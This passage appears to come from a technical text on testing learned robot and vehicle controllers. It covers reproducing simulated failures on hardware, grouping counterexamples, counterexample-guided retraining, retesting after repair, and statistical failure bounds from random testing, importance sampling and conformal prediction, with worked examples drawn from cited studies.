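A physical test can't reproduce the simulated conditions exactly, so the tester should draw perhaps 100 conditions that differ from w by no more than the setup error and count how many fail in simulation, because that fraction determines what a hardware test can show. If 10 percent of the nearby conditions fail, ten attempts on the machine have only a 65 percent chance of producing a failure, so ten passes would be weak evidence that the simulator was wrong.

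Finding the mildest version of the failure also helps, because a failure after one gust is much easier to understand than one after forty. The tester can scale all the disturbances down until the run passes, or remove them one at a time and keep each removal that doesn't make the failure go away. Programmers call the second method delta debugging. If the simulator can give different results for the same run, each removal needs several reruns, because a single pass may be luck.

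### Where the simulator and the machine differ

Errors in a simulator's physics can produce false failures. For example, the simulator may let a robot's foot sink slightly into the floor and then throw the leg upward. Repeating the run in a more accurate simulator filters out many of these cases, as in the multi-fidelity searches, where failures found in the rough simulator did not occur in the accurate one.

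If no simulator is clearly better, the tester can use two. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for tests that fail in both simulators with similar scores, because such failures are expected to be more reliable. This works only for mistakes that the simulators do not share. If both model the ground as dry and rigid, both will be wrong about a robot that slips on wet leaves. A failure that occurs in only one simulator is also worth checking before the tester discards it, because that simulator may be the only one that models the relevant effect.

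Simulators also miss failures. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) note in *RADIUM* that their method cannot predict failures the simulator does not model, such as a loose cable or a dropped data packet. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) adds that a simulated failure may differ in severity from the real one. Even formal verification doesn't remove the gap between simulation and hardware. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) tested only verified controllers on a physical cart-pole. One, which added a learned correction to a conventional controller, kept oscillating at 50 commands per second and oscillated more at 100. Another, trained by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, was severely unstable at 100.

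#### Simulated failures on a real robot

The clearest reproduction on hardware comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They tested a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller came from work that had helped a team win an underground robotics competition, and it rarely failed in practice. The team trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to make the robot fall in simulation. For the hardware test, the adversary could do two things:

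- change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and the turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second
- add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own orientation

Neither could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds. The team left out pushes because they could not reproduce them accurately on the real robot.

The robot lost its balance on flat ground in both simulation and reality, and the operators stopped the real robot before it hit the floor. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both. The simulator therefore predicted the failure and roughly how large the error had to be to cause it.

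An error of 3 degrees is also realistic, since the team used motion capture to measure peak errors of almost that size as the robot walked indoors. But the adversary also chose the timing of the errors and commands, and the measurements do not show how often ordinary errors would follow such a damaging pattern. The team also does not report how many times it repeated the hardware trials, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how reliably it does.

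Dawson and colleagues tested a tenth-scale car that overtakes other vehicles using a depth camera. Its controller combines a neural network with two conventional controllers, and the team trained it by gradient descent instead of reinforcement learning. The car failed in 4.4 percent of 1,000 simulated runs and in 5 of 20 real runs, with conditions drawn at random from the same distribution. If the true failure rate were 4.4 percent, five or more failures in 20 runs would have a probability of about 1 in 700. The simulator found failures that also occurred on the real car, but it badly underestimated how common failures were.

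### From many counterexamples to a few causes

A hundred confirmed counterexamples may come from two or three weaknesses. Grouping them takes several steps:

1. Sort the runs by the part of the specification they break.
2. Within each part, line the trajectories up at the moment of failure and compare the last few seconds. Runs that end the same way go into one group.
3. Find out which conditions distinguish each group from the runs that passed. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on safe and unsafe runs and rank the quantities by how much they help to separate the two. For a simulated humanoid, they kept the top fifth, which left nine quantities to examine.
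4. Take a few runs from each group, set one condition back to its normal value, and run them again.

The last step tests for a cause, while the earlier ones only find patterns. Suppose a search on a delivery robot returns 120 collisions, all with a heavy load, a wet floor and a delayed sensor. The reruns might give these results:

| Group | Runs | Normal load | Dry floor | No delay | Likely cause |
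|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | passes | fails | passes | heavy load and late readings together |
| B | 45 | fails | passes | fails | low friction |
| C | 5 | fails | fails | fails | something else, perhaps the route |

Combinations like the one in group A are easy to miss when a tester varies only one kind of disturbance at a time. Shi and colleagues trained adversaries that could use only commands, only orientation errors or only pushes, and none could make the robot fall, but every combination of two succeeded.

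Their adversary also tended to settle on one strategy in each training run. By changing its rewards, they got it to produce three kinds of failure: falling over, hitting a leg with the body, and overloading a knee motor. Each may need a different remedy.

Retraining is the right remedy only if the controller is at fault. If the formula or the simulator is wrong, it needs to be corrected. If no controller could avoid the failure, the machine or its operating limits have to change.

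### Correcting the decision before the failure

The simplest way to retrain is to add the failing conditions to the training set and continue. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta try to change less of the controller. Their method works as follows:

1. Find failing trajectories with Bayesian optimization, using 200 tests.
2. On each trajectory, find the first state at which the controller's choice breaks the requirement. They call this the saddle point.
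3. Train a corrective policy that starts from states before the saddle point. Its reward is the ordinary reward plus a weighted score for satisfying the requirement.
4. Update the original controller so that, in those states, it becomes more likely to choose the corrective policy's actions.

In their example, an agent crosses a grid and passes through a forbidden cell. The correction begins one cell earlier, where the corrective policy moves the agent up instead of left.

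Changing a heavy machine's action one step before a failure is too late to prevent it. The car from an earlier section, which travels at 25 m/s and brakes at about 3 m/s², breaks its rule near the obstacle, but it should have started braking 100 meters earlier. The tester can look for the last recoverable state by handing control to a cautious backup controller at earlier and earlier points in the run until the backup avoids the failure.

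The update in step 4 adapts PPO, the training algorithm introduced earlier. Ordinary PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one and stops rewarding the change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead use

r = π(a | s) / π_c(a | s),

where π is the controller they are correcting and π_c is the corrective policy. They then maximize the smaller of r and r clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

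Suppose ε is 0.2, and the original controller chooses the safe action with probability 0.1 while the corrective policy chooses it with probability 0.8. In ordinary PPO, the objective stops rewarding increases in the controller's probability beyond 0.12 in one round of updates. With the new ratio, the probability can keep rising to 0.96. The clipping therefore no longer keeps the new controller close to the old one, although the paper presents closeness as an advantage of the method. Any closeness has to come from making few updates in few states.

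They compared the refined controller with three others they trained from scratch. The table gives the number of failures found for each. The figures for the original controller are averages over 20 searches.

| Task | Original | Penalty for violations | Penalty, counterexamples only | Penalty, original runs and counterexamples | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174.4 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
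| Pendulum | 80.1 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 40.6 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 40.9 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the refined controllers produced no counterexamples in 200 further tests, but their table lists 89 for the pendulum. The same row also lists 89 for the controller with only a penalty, so the refined controller's figure may be a copying error. If it is correct, refinement did not help the pendulum, and full retraining was much better. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether the text or the table is right.

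The walker results support the method most strongly. Full retraining took 8 million steps and left 41 failures, while the corrective policy and the update took 2.82 million steps and left none. However, the 2.82 million steps exclude those used to train the original controller. On the same task, a controller trained only on failures failed 145 times, more than three times as often as the original, because it had never learned to handle ordinary conditions.

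The effect of refinement on ordinary performance is less clear. The paper's reward curves cover only the original and corrective policies. For the refined controller, the paper reports how far its states differ from the original's, but a small difference in states can still mean a large difference in reward. The errors in the printed specifications, described earlier, also make it unclear what some of the failures were.

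### Training against a falsifier

Engineers can run the falsifier during training instead of repairing a finished controller. Wang and colleagues did this for a braking assistant and a cruise controller that follow another car. They first trained each controller for 200,000 steps without an adversary, because early interference slows learning. Then, at every tenth training iteration, they used the toolbox S-TaLiRo to search for ten combinations of starting distance, starting speed and acceleration of the lead car that made the current controller collide or drive backward. They continued training on those combinations.

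They compared this with ordinary training on recorded German motorway traffic and with training against a reinforcement learning adversary. They trained ten controllers with each method and tested them on 28,037 recorded scenarios and the same number of random ones, none of which came from a falsifier. The table gives the average share of runs that ended in a collision.

| System and traffic | Ordinary training | Learned adversary | Falsifier |
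|---|---|---|---|
| Braking assistant, recorded | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking assistant, random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, recorded | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Cruise control, random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |

For the braking assistant in recorded traffic, this is a drop from about 1,290 collisions per controller to about 4. Wang and colleagues attribute the falsifier's lead to the fact that a learned adversary looks for low reward, which need not mean danger. That makes sense for cruise control, where driving too slowly also lowers the reward, but it can't explain the result for the braking assistant, which is penalized only for colliding or reversing. There, the falsifier may do better because its robustness value measures how close each run came to a collision, while the learned adversary gets no signal until one happens.

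The braking assistant is also a poor test of side effects, because its reward gives a perfect score to a car that stops and never moves again. The cruise controller does lose reward for falling behind, and its total reward rose slightly.

#### Safer ships that reach their goals less often

The side effects were much larger in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026). The paper's controller steers a ship toward a goal and must give way to one other ship under the international collision rules. For example, once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the ship has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees.

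In each training iteration, a falsifier takes 16 new situations and looks for movements of the other ship that make the current controller break a rule. It simulates each situation up to 320 times. The search looks first for movements that lead to an encounter, because the controller can only break a rule during one, and then for movements that cause a violation. The other ship must obey its own rules. The results go into a pool of 1,024 situations, where they replace the oldest ones first. All training runs use situations from this pool.

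The team tried CMA-ES, particle swarm optimization and simulated annealing as search methods. They trained ten controllers with each method for 20 million steps and compared them with ten controllers trained on random situations. The table gives the averages over 10,000 new random situations.

| Share of runs | Random training | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
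| Ship reached its goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Ship obeyed, when a rule applied | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| No violation | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |

When a rule applied, the ships trained against a falsifier broke it about half as often. But they more often got into encounters where a rule applied, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3 percent to about 3.6 percent. The training also reduced the share of ships that reached their goals by about 30 percentage points.

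The time limit may account for part of that loss. A run lasts 80 steps of 15 seconds, or 20 minutes. At the preferred speeds of 7.5 to 10 m/s, a ship covers 9 to 12 km in that time, and the goal is between 8 and 12.5 km away. A ship that makes a wide, safe turn can run out of time. The team also tuned the training settings for the random method and reused them for the others.

On 10,000 harder situations, when a rule applied, controllers obeyed it 36 percent of the time after random training and 72 to 73 percent of the time after training with a falsifier. Each controller reached its goal in only 26 to 31 percent of runs. The gap in obedience is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the team drew the harder situations from the falsifiers' own training pools. The controllers trained against falsifiers had already practiced on situations of this kind, and in some cases on the same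 ones.

Shi and colleagues warn that too many hard cases make a controller overcautious. When they retrained the walking robot, they took only 5 percent of the disturbances from the adversary and kept the rest random. The retrained robot withstood a new adversary with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s on all four kinds of terrain. Walking and ship navigation are too different to compare directly, but a small share of counterexamples seems a sensible place to start, and the tester can raise it if the failures persist.

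### Searching again after retraining

A retrained controller that passes every old counterexample may still have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simple walking controller trained without sideways pushes. An adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing it toward one side. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes but still fell when a second adversary pushed it toward the other side. Another round of retraining improved its resistance in both directions.

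Xiong and colleagues compared replaying old failures with searching again. They left the controller unchanged and added a shield, which monitors the system's state and switches to a backup policy when a classifier predicts danger. For the simulated humanoid, the shield prevented 91.9 percent of the failures that a search had found in the original controller. When they ran the same search on the shielded humanoid, it found only 22.9 percent fewer unsafe states than it had with the original controller. Replaying the old failures alone would therefore have greatly overstated the shield's effect.

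The gap was sometimes smaller. For one of the simulated four-legged robots, the two figures were 94.3 and 93.6 percent, and for a pendulum both were 100 percent. A tester can't know in advance how large the gap will be, so every retrained or shielded controller needs a new search.

Fixed disturbance sequences are an especially weak test of a retrained controller. Once the controller acts differently, the system reaches different states, and a gust that used to come at the worst moment now comes at a harmless one. An adversary that reacts to the new controller avoids this problem if the tester retrains the adversary too.

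The new search should preferably use a different method. If Bayesian optimization supplied the counterexamples, the controller has learned to handle the kind of condition that Bayesian optimization tends to find. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta used the same method before and after refinement, so they may have found no counterexamples afterward partly because the method missed them. The second method also has to be strong enough to find the remaining failures. Shi and colleagues tried four standard push tests, such as random pushes and short impacts, on their simple walking controller. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused one every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics who tried for five minutes each, only three made the controller fall.

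A reasonable retest has five parts:

1. Before retraining, set aside one whole group of counterexamples. If the tester splits the failures at random instead, near copies of the training cases end up in the test.
2. After retraining, replay all the old counterexamples, including the ones set aside.
3. Run a new search with the original method and another with a different one. Give both the budget that found failures in the old controller.
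4. Measure reward, goal completion and failure rate in ordinary random conditions, using the same conditions for the old and new controllers.
5. Add any new counterexamples to the old ones and retrain again if necessary.

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the same loop and keeps the old counterexamples in each round, so that a new repair does not undo an earlier one. If a verifier searches for the counterexamples and the loop ends, the final controller is safe, but the loop is not guaranteed to end. With a falsifier, the loop can end because the search missed the remaining failures.

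Dawson and colleagues search for new failures during the repair, alternating between adjusting the controller and drawing failures for the adjusted version. Their method draws failures according to both probability and severity, which gives a more varied set than looking only for the worst case. For the small car, repair reduced the failure rate from 4.4 to 0.6 percent in simulation and from 5 in 20 runs to 1 in 20 on hardware. The hardware result is encouraging but uncertain, because if repair had made no difference, the old controller would still have had at least five of the six failures by chance about 9 percent of the time.

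Retraining usually produces several candidate controllers, from different random seeds or different points in training, and simulation may not show which is best on the real machine. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ranked 13 versions of a walking controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, by average reward in simulation and on the real robot. The correlation between the simulated and real rankings was below 0.25, both for ordinary simulation and for simulation with a learned adversary. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

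They also tested five versions on uneven ground made of foam, baseballs and plastic discs. The ranking by overall performance was identical in simulation and on the real machine, but for stability alone the correlation between the two was −0.3. Five versions are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and average reward is not the same as safety. Still, a tester who can run hardware trials should try several of the retrained versions on the machine, because the one with the best simulated score may not perform best there.

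## What a search that finds nothing shows

If a search uses its whole budget of 200 runs and every run passes, either the controller meets its specification almost everywhere in W, or the search was too weak to find the places where it doesn't. The log of passed runs looks the same in both cases. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that users of automated software testing also ask what assurance a campaign provides if it exposes no bugs. A tester can check how strong the search was, but a numerical bound on the failure probability requires tests chosen differently.

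### Was the search too weak?

The most direct check is to run the same search on a controller with a known fault. A version saved earlier in training works well because it usually fails more often and in related ways. The tester can also plant a fault, for example by making a robot arm react late whenever its load exceeds 2.8 kg. In either case, the tester keeps W, the specification and the budget the same. If the search misses a fault that makes 1 percent of random runs fail, then finding nothing on the final controller is poor evidence that it has no faults that frequent.

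One success may be luck, so the tester should repeat the check with new random seeds. If the search finds the fault in 20 out of 20 attempts, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it finds this fault at least 86 percent of the time. Good results on someone else's benchmark can't replace this check, because the best search method varied across Xu and colleagues' tasks.

A comparison with random testing can expose a broken search. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, examined the original code of MDPFuzz, one of the tools in the cart-pole comparison of Lin and colleagues. In one task, each run overwrote the stored starting states, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended. In another, about 20 percent of the tests that should have been changed were identical to the originals. A search with such bugs still runs to the end and prints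 a normal report. Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote the tool and tried it on seven tasks. In most cases, it found more failures without its main feature, a statistical model that steers the search toward unfamiliar behavior.

Guided searches for driving failures have had similar trouble. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) could not confirm an earlier finding that a search based on reinforcement learning beats random testing, although a redesigned version of the search did.

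*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five search methods with random testing on three tasks. Random testing outperformed many of them on simple tasks, while guidance mattered more on complex ones. However, the tested controllers failed in 1.1 to 7.2 percent of random runs, so random testing needed only about 14 to 91 runs on average to find a failure. Guidance can matter much more when failures are rarer. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adaptive stress testing and a second guided method found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none.

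If neither method finds a safety violation in the final controller, the comparison doesn't show which method searches better, so it should also include the faulty controller.

Two further checks use the robustness values from the final controller:

- **Repeat the search with new seeds.** If the lowest values from ten searches range from 0.05 to 0.6, most of the searches got stuck. If they all end near 0.3, that is encouraging, but all ten may share a blind spot, such as a badly chosen length scale.
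- **Plot the lowest value so far against the number of runs.** A curve that is still falling at the end means that the budget was too small. A flat curve means that the search has either reached the minimum or stopped exploring. If random testing reaches a lower value with the same budget, the search has a problem.

Random testing also gives a reference for the plot. If no two runs tie, then after 200 random runs, another 200 have an even chance of producing a new lowest value, because the lowest of all 400 is equally likely to fall in either half. A curve from random testing will therefore always drop again eventually, unless it reaches a lowest possible value that many runs share.

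Testers sometimes report how well the tests cover W. Corso and colleagues describe several such measures, including one that computes the distance from each point on a grid over W to the nearest test. The result depends heavily on the grid. Dividing each of six parameters into two intervals gives 64 cells, and 200 random tests reach about 96 percent of them. Dividing each parameter into ten gives a million cells, and the same tests reach at most 0.02 percent. Coverage can reveal a large untested region, but it does not measure the probability of failure.

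### The bound from independent random tests

Let p be the unknown failure probability under a stated distribution. One random run passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all pass with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If p is large, a clean result is unlikely. The tester finds the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

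If the controller passes all N runs, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability per run is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N), because N passes in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance if the probability were any higher. For more than about 50 runs, this bound is close to 3/N.

| Independent runs, all passed | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
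| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The car maker in the first section, which could tolerate one crash in 100 million miles, would need about 300 million crash-free miles to be 95 percent confident that its cars crash no more often than that.

Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule for averages, which gives a bound of 9.6 percent for 200 clean runs instead of 1.5 percent. To reach 1 percent, it requires 18,445 clean runs instead of 299. Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's is looser because it does not account for how little pass-or-fail results vary when failures are rare.

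The 95 percent refers to the method rather than to this particular controller. If many controllers each fail in 1.5 percent of runs, about one in twenty will still get through 200 runs without failing. This matters when a team retrains and retests until a controller passes. If ten successive controllers have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The team should report every attempt or require higher confidence for each one.

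A failed run also has to stay in the record. One failure in 200 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5 to 2.35 percent, and a team that still wants to claim a bound of 1 percent needs 473 runs in total with no more than that one failure. Dropping the failed run, or stopping as soon as the results look good, invalidates the calculation.

If the simulator has random elements, each run needs a new seed as well as new conditions. Otherwise, the bound covers only the one seed the tester used.

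#### The bound depends on the distribution

Suppose an arm is given loads of 0 to 3 kg and drops every load above 2.9 kg. If the tester draws loads uniformly, 3.3 percent of runs fail. In a warehouse where workers fill most crates to the limit, 30 percent of loads might exceed 2.9 kg, and the same controller would fail in 30 percent of runs.

A tester who knows roughly how the test and service distributions differ can convert the bound to one for service. If no condition is more than r times as common in service as in the test, the failure probability in service is at most r times the bound. For r = 2, a bound of 1.5 percent becomes 3 percent. But when the parameters are independent, their factors multiply. If each of six parameters has some values that are twice as common in service, r can reach 64, which raises the bound to about 95 percent and makes it useless. Drawing the test conditions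 from service records is usually better.

### Why 200 guided tests are not 200 random ones

If a guided search is better than random testing at finding failures, 200 guided passes may be at least as reassuring as 200 random ones. The formula can't establish this, because it applies only when every run has the same chance p of hitting a failure, whatever happened in earlier runs.

Suppose a search draws 20 random tests, finds a near miss and uses its other 180 runs to test close to it. If the failures are elsewhere in W, those 180 runs cannot find them. The 20 random tests alone support a bound of 13.9 percent, and the other runs do not tighten it.

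The same thing happens in ordinary software testing, where *STADS* (2018) calls it adaptive sampling bias. The search changes how it samples based on earlier results, which distorts any statistic computed from the samples. The bias was largest in the first 12 hours of a campaign, when discoveries came quickly, and shrank as they slowed. A search of a few hundred simulated runs may never get past that early stage.

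If the tester reserves a fifth of the budget for random tests and draws them independently of the search results, those tests do support the bound. With a budget of 200 tests, the 40 random ones give a bound of 7.2 percent. A bound of 1 percent requires 299 random tests in addition to the search.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Let p(w) be the probability of condition w in service and q(w) its probability in the test. The estimate of the failure probability is

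(1/N) × the sum of p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ) over all failing runs.

The ratio p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ) is the weight of a run. A condition that the test makes ten times as common gets a weight of 0.1. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every failing condition some chance of appearing.

Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in 1 percent of its flights. It crashes in 10 percent of those flights and never otherwise, so its failure probability is 0.1 percent. With 1,000 ordinary random runs, a tester expects one crash and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Now suppose the test includes a gust in half of the runs. Each gust run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 500 runs have a gust and about 50 of them crash, so the estimate is

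50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

The standard error is about 0.014 percent. Ordinary random testing would need more than 50,000 runs for the same precision.

#### A missed failure region

The method can also go badly wrong. Suppose the drone has a second fault that makes it crash in 0.5 percent of calm flights, which brings its true failure probability to about 0.6 percent. The tester does not know about this fault and puts a gust in 99 percent of the 1,000 runs, leaving only about ten calm ones.

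There is a 95 percent chance that none of the ten calm runs crashes, in which case the tester reports a failure probability of 0.10 percent with a standard error of 0.01 percent. This estimate is six times too low, and the standard error does not reflect that because it is calculated from the same incomplete data. In the remaining cases, a calm run crashes, and its weight of 99 raises the estimate to about 10 percent. Almost every estimate is therefore wrong, although the average over many repetitions is correct.

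One warning sign is a low effective sample size, which Corso and colleagues recommend comparing with the actual number of runs. It is

(sum of all weights)² / (sum of all squared weights).

In the example, this is about 510 when half of the runs have gusts and about 10 when 99 percent do, because only about ten runs then represent ordinary flying conditions.

A safer design draws a share α of the tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. No importance weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

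They also point out that the usual formulas for pass-or-fail results do not apply to weighted results. They derive a replacement, which gives the following upper bound at confidence 1 − β:

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) × (largest weight) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term is costly when N is small. For the drone with one fault and 1,000 runs, half of them with gusts, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 1.8 percent, although the estimate is 0.1 percent. With a million runs, the bound is 0.103 percent, slightly better than the 0.105 percent from ordinary random tests.

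In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller had to stay within a certain height range. With a million runs and a confidence of 99.9999 percent, the weighted bound on the failure probability was 1.38 percent and the ordinary bound was 1.43 percent, compared with a true value of about 1.37 percent. Importance sampling can give a precise estimate with few runs, but a guaranteed bound of this kind still takes many.

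If a weighted test finds no failures, a simpler argument works better. With a largest possible weight of 2, no failure can be more than twice as common in service as in the test. A thousand runs without a failure bound the failure probability at 0.3 percent in the test, and therefore at 0.6 percent in service. This requires q to stay fixed throughout the test.

### Learning where the failures are

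Choosing a good q requires some idea of where the controller fails, but a well-trained controller provides few examples of failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues addressed this by using the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which had also sped up their search. They trained a neural network on the logged episodes to predict the probability of failure, f(w), as INDAGO later did. The network also took training progress as an input so that it could make predictions for the final controller.

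To estimate the failure probability, the method draws a starting condition w from the ordinary distribution and runs it with probability √f(w), where f(w) is the predicted probability of failure from w. It weights each failure by 1/√f(w), then rescales the result to correct for the discarded conditions. It uses the square root because the same starting condition can lead to either a pass or a failure. This spreads the tests over moderately risky conditions as well as the worst ones, and provably minimizes the variance of the estimate if f is exact.

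The methods were compared by how many runs each needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95 percent of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor also helped choose among controllers. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved during training, random testing had found no failure in 36 by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. The method with the predictor selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

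All this assumes that the final controller fails in the same ways as its predecessors. If training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low probability, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check for this because they had run the humanoid 20 million times to measure the true rate, but a tester with a slow simulator would not have that measurement. As a safeguard, they suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the number of runs, and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures.

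#### How much random testing to keep

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured what happens without such a safeguard. Their method starts with a surrogate trained on other agents and updates it with results from the agent under test. It draws the conditions for a share ε of the tests from the ordinary distribution, and for the rest it keeps drawing until the surrogate predicts a failure.

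The table gives results for a two-legged walker after 150,000 tests. These results come from a separate set of conditions whose outcomes the team already knew.

| Random share ε | Flagged conditions that fail | Failures that the surrogate flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 27.0% |
| 50% | 23.2% | 44.7% |

Without random tests, more than 95 percent of all failures are in conditions that the search no longer tests, even though nearly a third of the conditions it selects lead to a failure. Learning from its own selections made the surrogate much narrower, since it had flagged 41 percent of the failures before the updates. Making even 5 percent of the tests random raised the failure rate among selected conditions and reduced the share of failures in untested conditions. Yang and colleagues recommend a 20 percent random share as a compromise when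 tests are plentiful.

They note that testing will eventually cover all failures if any nonzero share of the tests is random, but a real campaign ends long before that. With 1,000 tests and ε = 0.05, only about 50 tests are random, and these can easily miss a failure region that makes up 1 percent of W.

The importance weights correct the surrogate's training, but they could also be used to estimate a failure probability. If the surrogate flags 5 percent of all conditions and ε is 0.2, a flagged test has a weight of 0.06 and an unflagged test has a weight of 5.

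He, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated failure probabilities this way in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. A four-legged robot walked over simulated bumps and hollows, and a learned risk model chose the terrain. The estimated failure probability, from about 120,000 runs per controller, was 0.036 percent before retraining and 0.015 percent after it. Ordinary random terrain would have produced about 43 failures of the original controller in that many runs, while the terrain chosen by the risk model produced at least 681.

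The same risk model also selected the training data and determined during each run whether a specialist controller should take over. He and colleagues present this as a convenience, because the evaluation needs no separate model. But sharing the model also means that a danger it doesn't detect is rare in training, rarely triggers the specialist, and is rare in the test. An independent set of random runs would be a useful check.

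A small weighted sample can contain little information. In a test where a physical robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2 to 3.7 percent, but the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past results to give a guarantee about the next one, without assuming a particular distribution. It requires the results to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one distribution. If a tester does 200 such runs and then one more, each of the 201 is equally likely to have the lowest robustness value, so the chance that the new run scores below all the others is at most 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. If the first 200 all passed, the new run can fail only by scoring below all of them.

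The 0.5 percent is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the first 200 runs. Some sets of 200 runs are luckier than others, so a tester who wants to account for having drawn a lucky set still needs the 1.5 percent from the zero-failure bound.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied conformal prediction to a simulated car that overtakes another while a third comes toward it. A simple controller drives until a learned safety value predicts trouble, then a second controller trained by reinforcement learning takes over. To account for errors in the safety value, they compared its predictions with actual outcomes from 10,000 states. They then subtracted from every prediction a correction large enough to cover about 94 percent of the overestimates.

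The simple controller alone collided or left the road in 46 percent of 50 runs. With the learned safety system, five separately trained versions did so in 2 to 22 percent. The worst version had the largest correction and should have been the most cautious. Tabbara and colleagues explain that the correction made the second controller take over much earlier, in states it had rarely encountered during training. The original 10,000 states no longer represented the states the car reached, so the guarantee did not apply.

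They solve this by testing the finished system again from N new starting conditions and counting the failures, k. The probability of a safe run then follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. For k = 0, its lower 5 percent point is 0.05^(1/N), which gives exactly the zero-failure bound. For two failures in 50 runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is 12 percent, three times the observed rate. The runs must be new because the bound is too optimistic if the tester uses the same 50 runs both to choose the best of five versions and to certify it.

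Another option is to limit how much the system changes. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) start from a conformal bound on the error of a learned model of the machine. A controller designed with this bound visits different states, where the model may be less accurate. They therefore update the controller in small steps and calculate how much each step can increase the error, so that they can enlarge the bound to match.

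Neither method protects against conditions missing from the tests. Suppose 200 runs without a failure, all on dry floors, give an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the failure probability. The robot then moves to a building where 5 percent of runs are on wet floors. If it fails on every wet floor, its failure probability there could be as high as 5 + 0.95 × 1.5 ≈ 6.4 percent.

### Scenario bounds

A scenario bound can also show the margin by which the controller passes. Suppose the lowest robustness value in 299 independent random runs is 0.2. The chance that all 299 runs missed the worst 1 percent of possible runs is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. If at least one run fell in that worst 1 percent, no more than 1 percent of possible runs can score below 0.2. The tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of possible runs score 0.2 or more.

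The calculation changes if the tester uses the same runs to adjust the controller, because the adjusted controller fits those particular conditions. *From Global to Local* (2026) gives a sufficient number of runs for convex problems, which are optimization problems without misleading local minima:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d).

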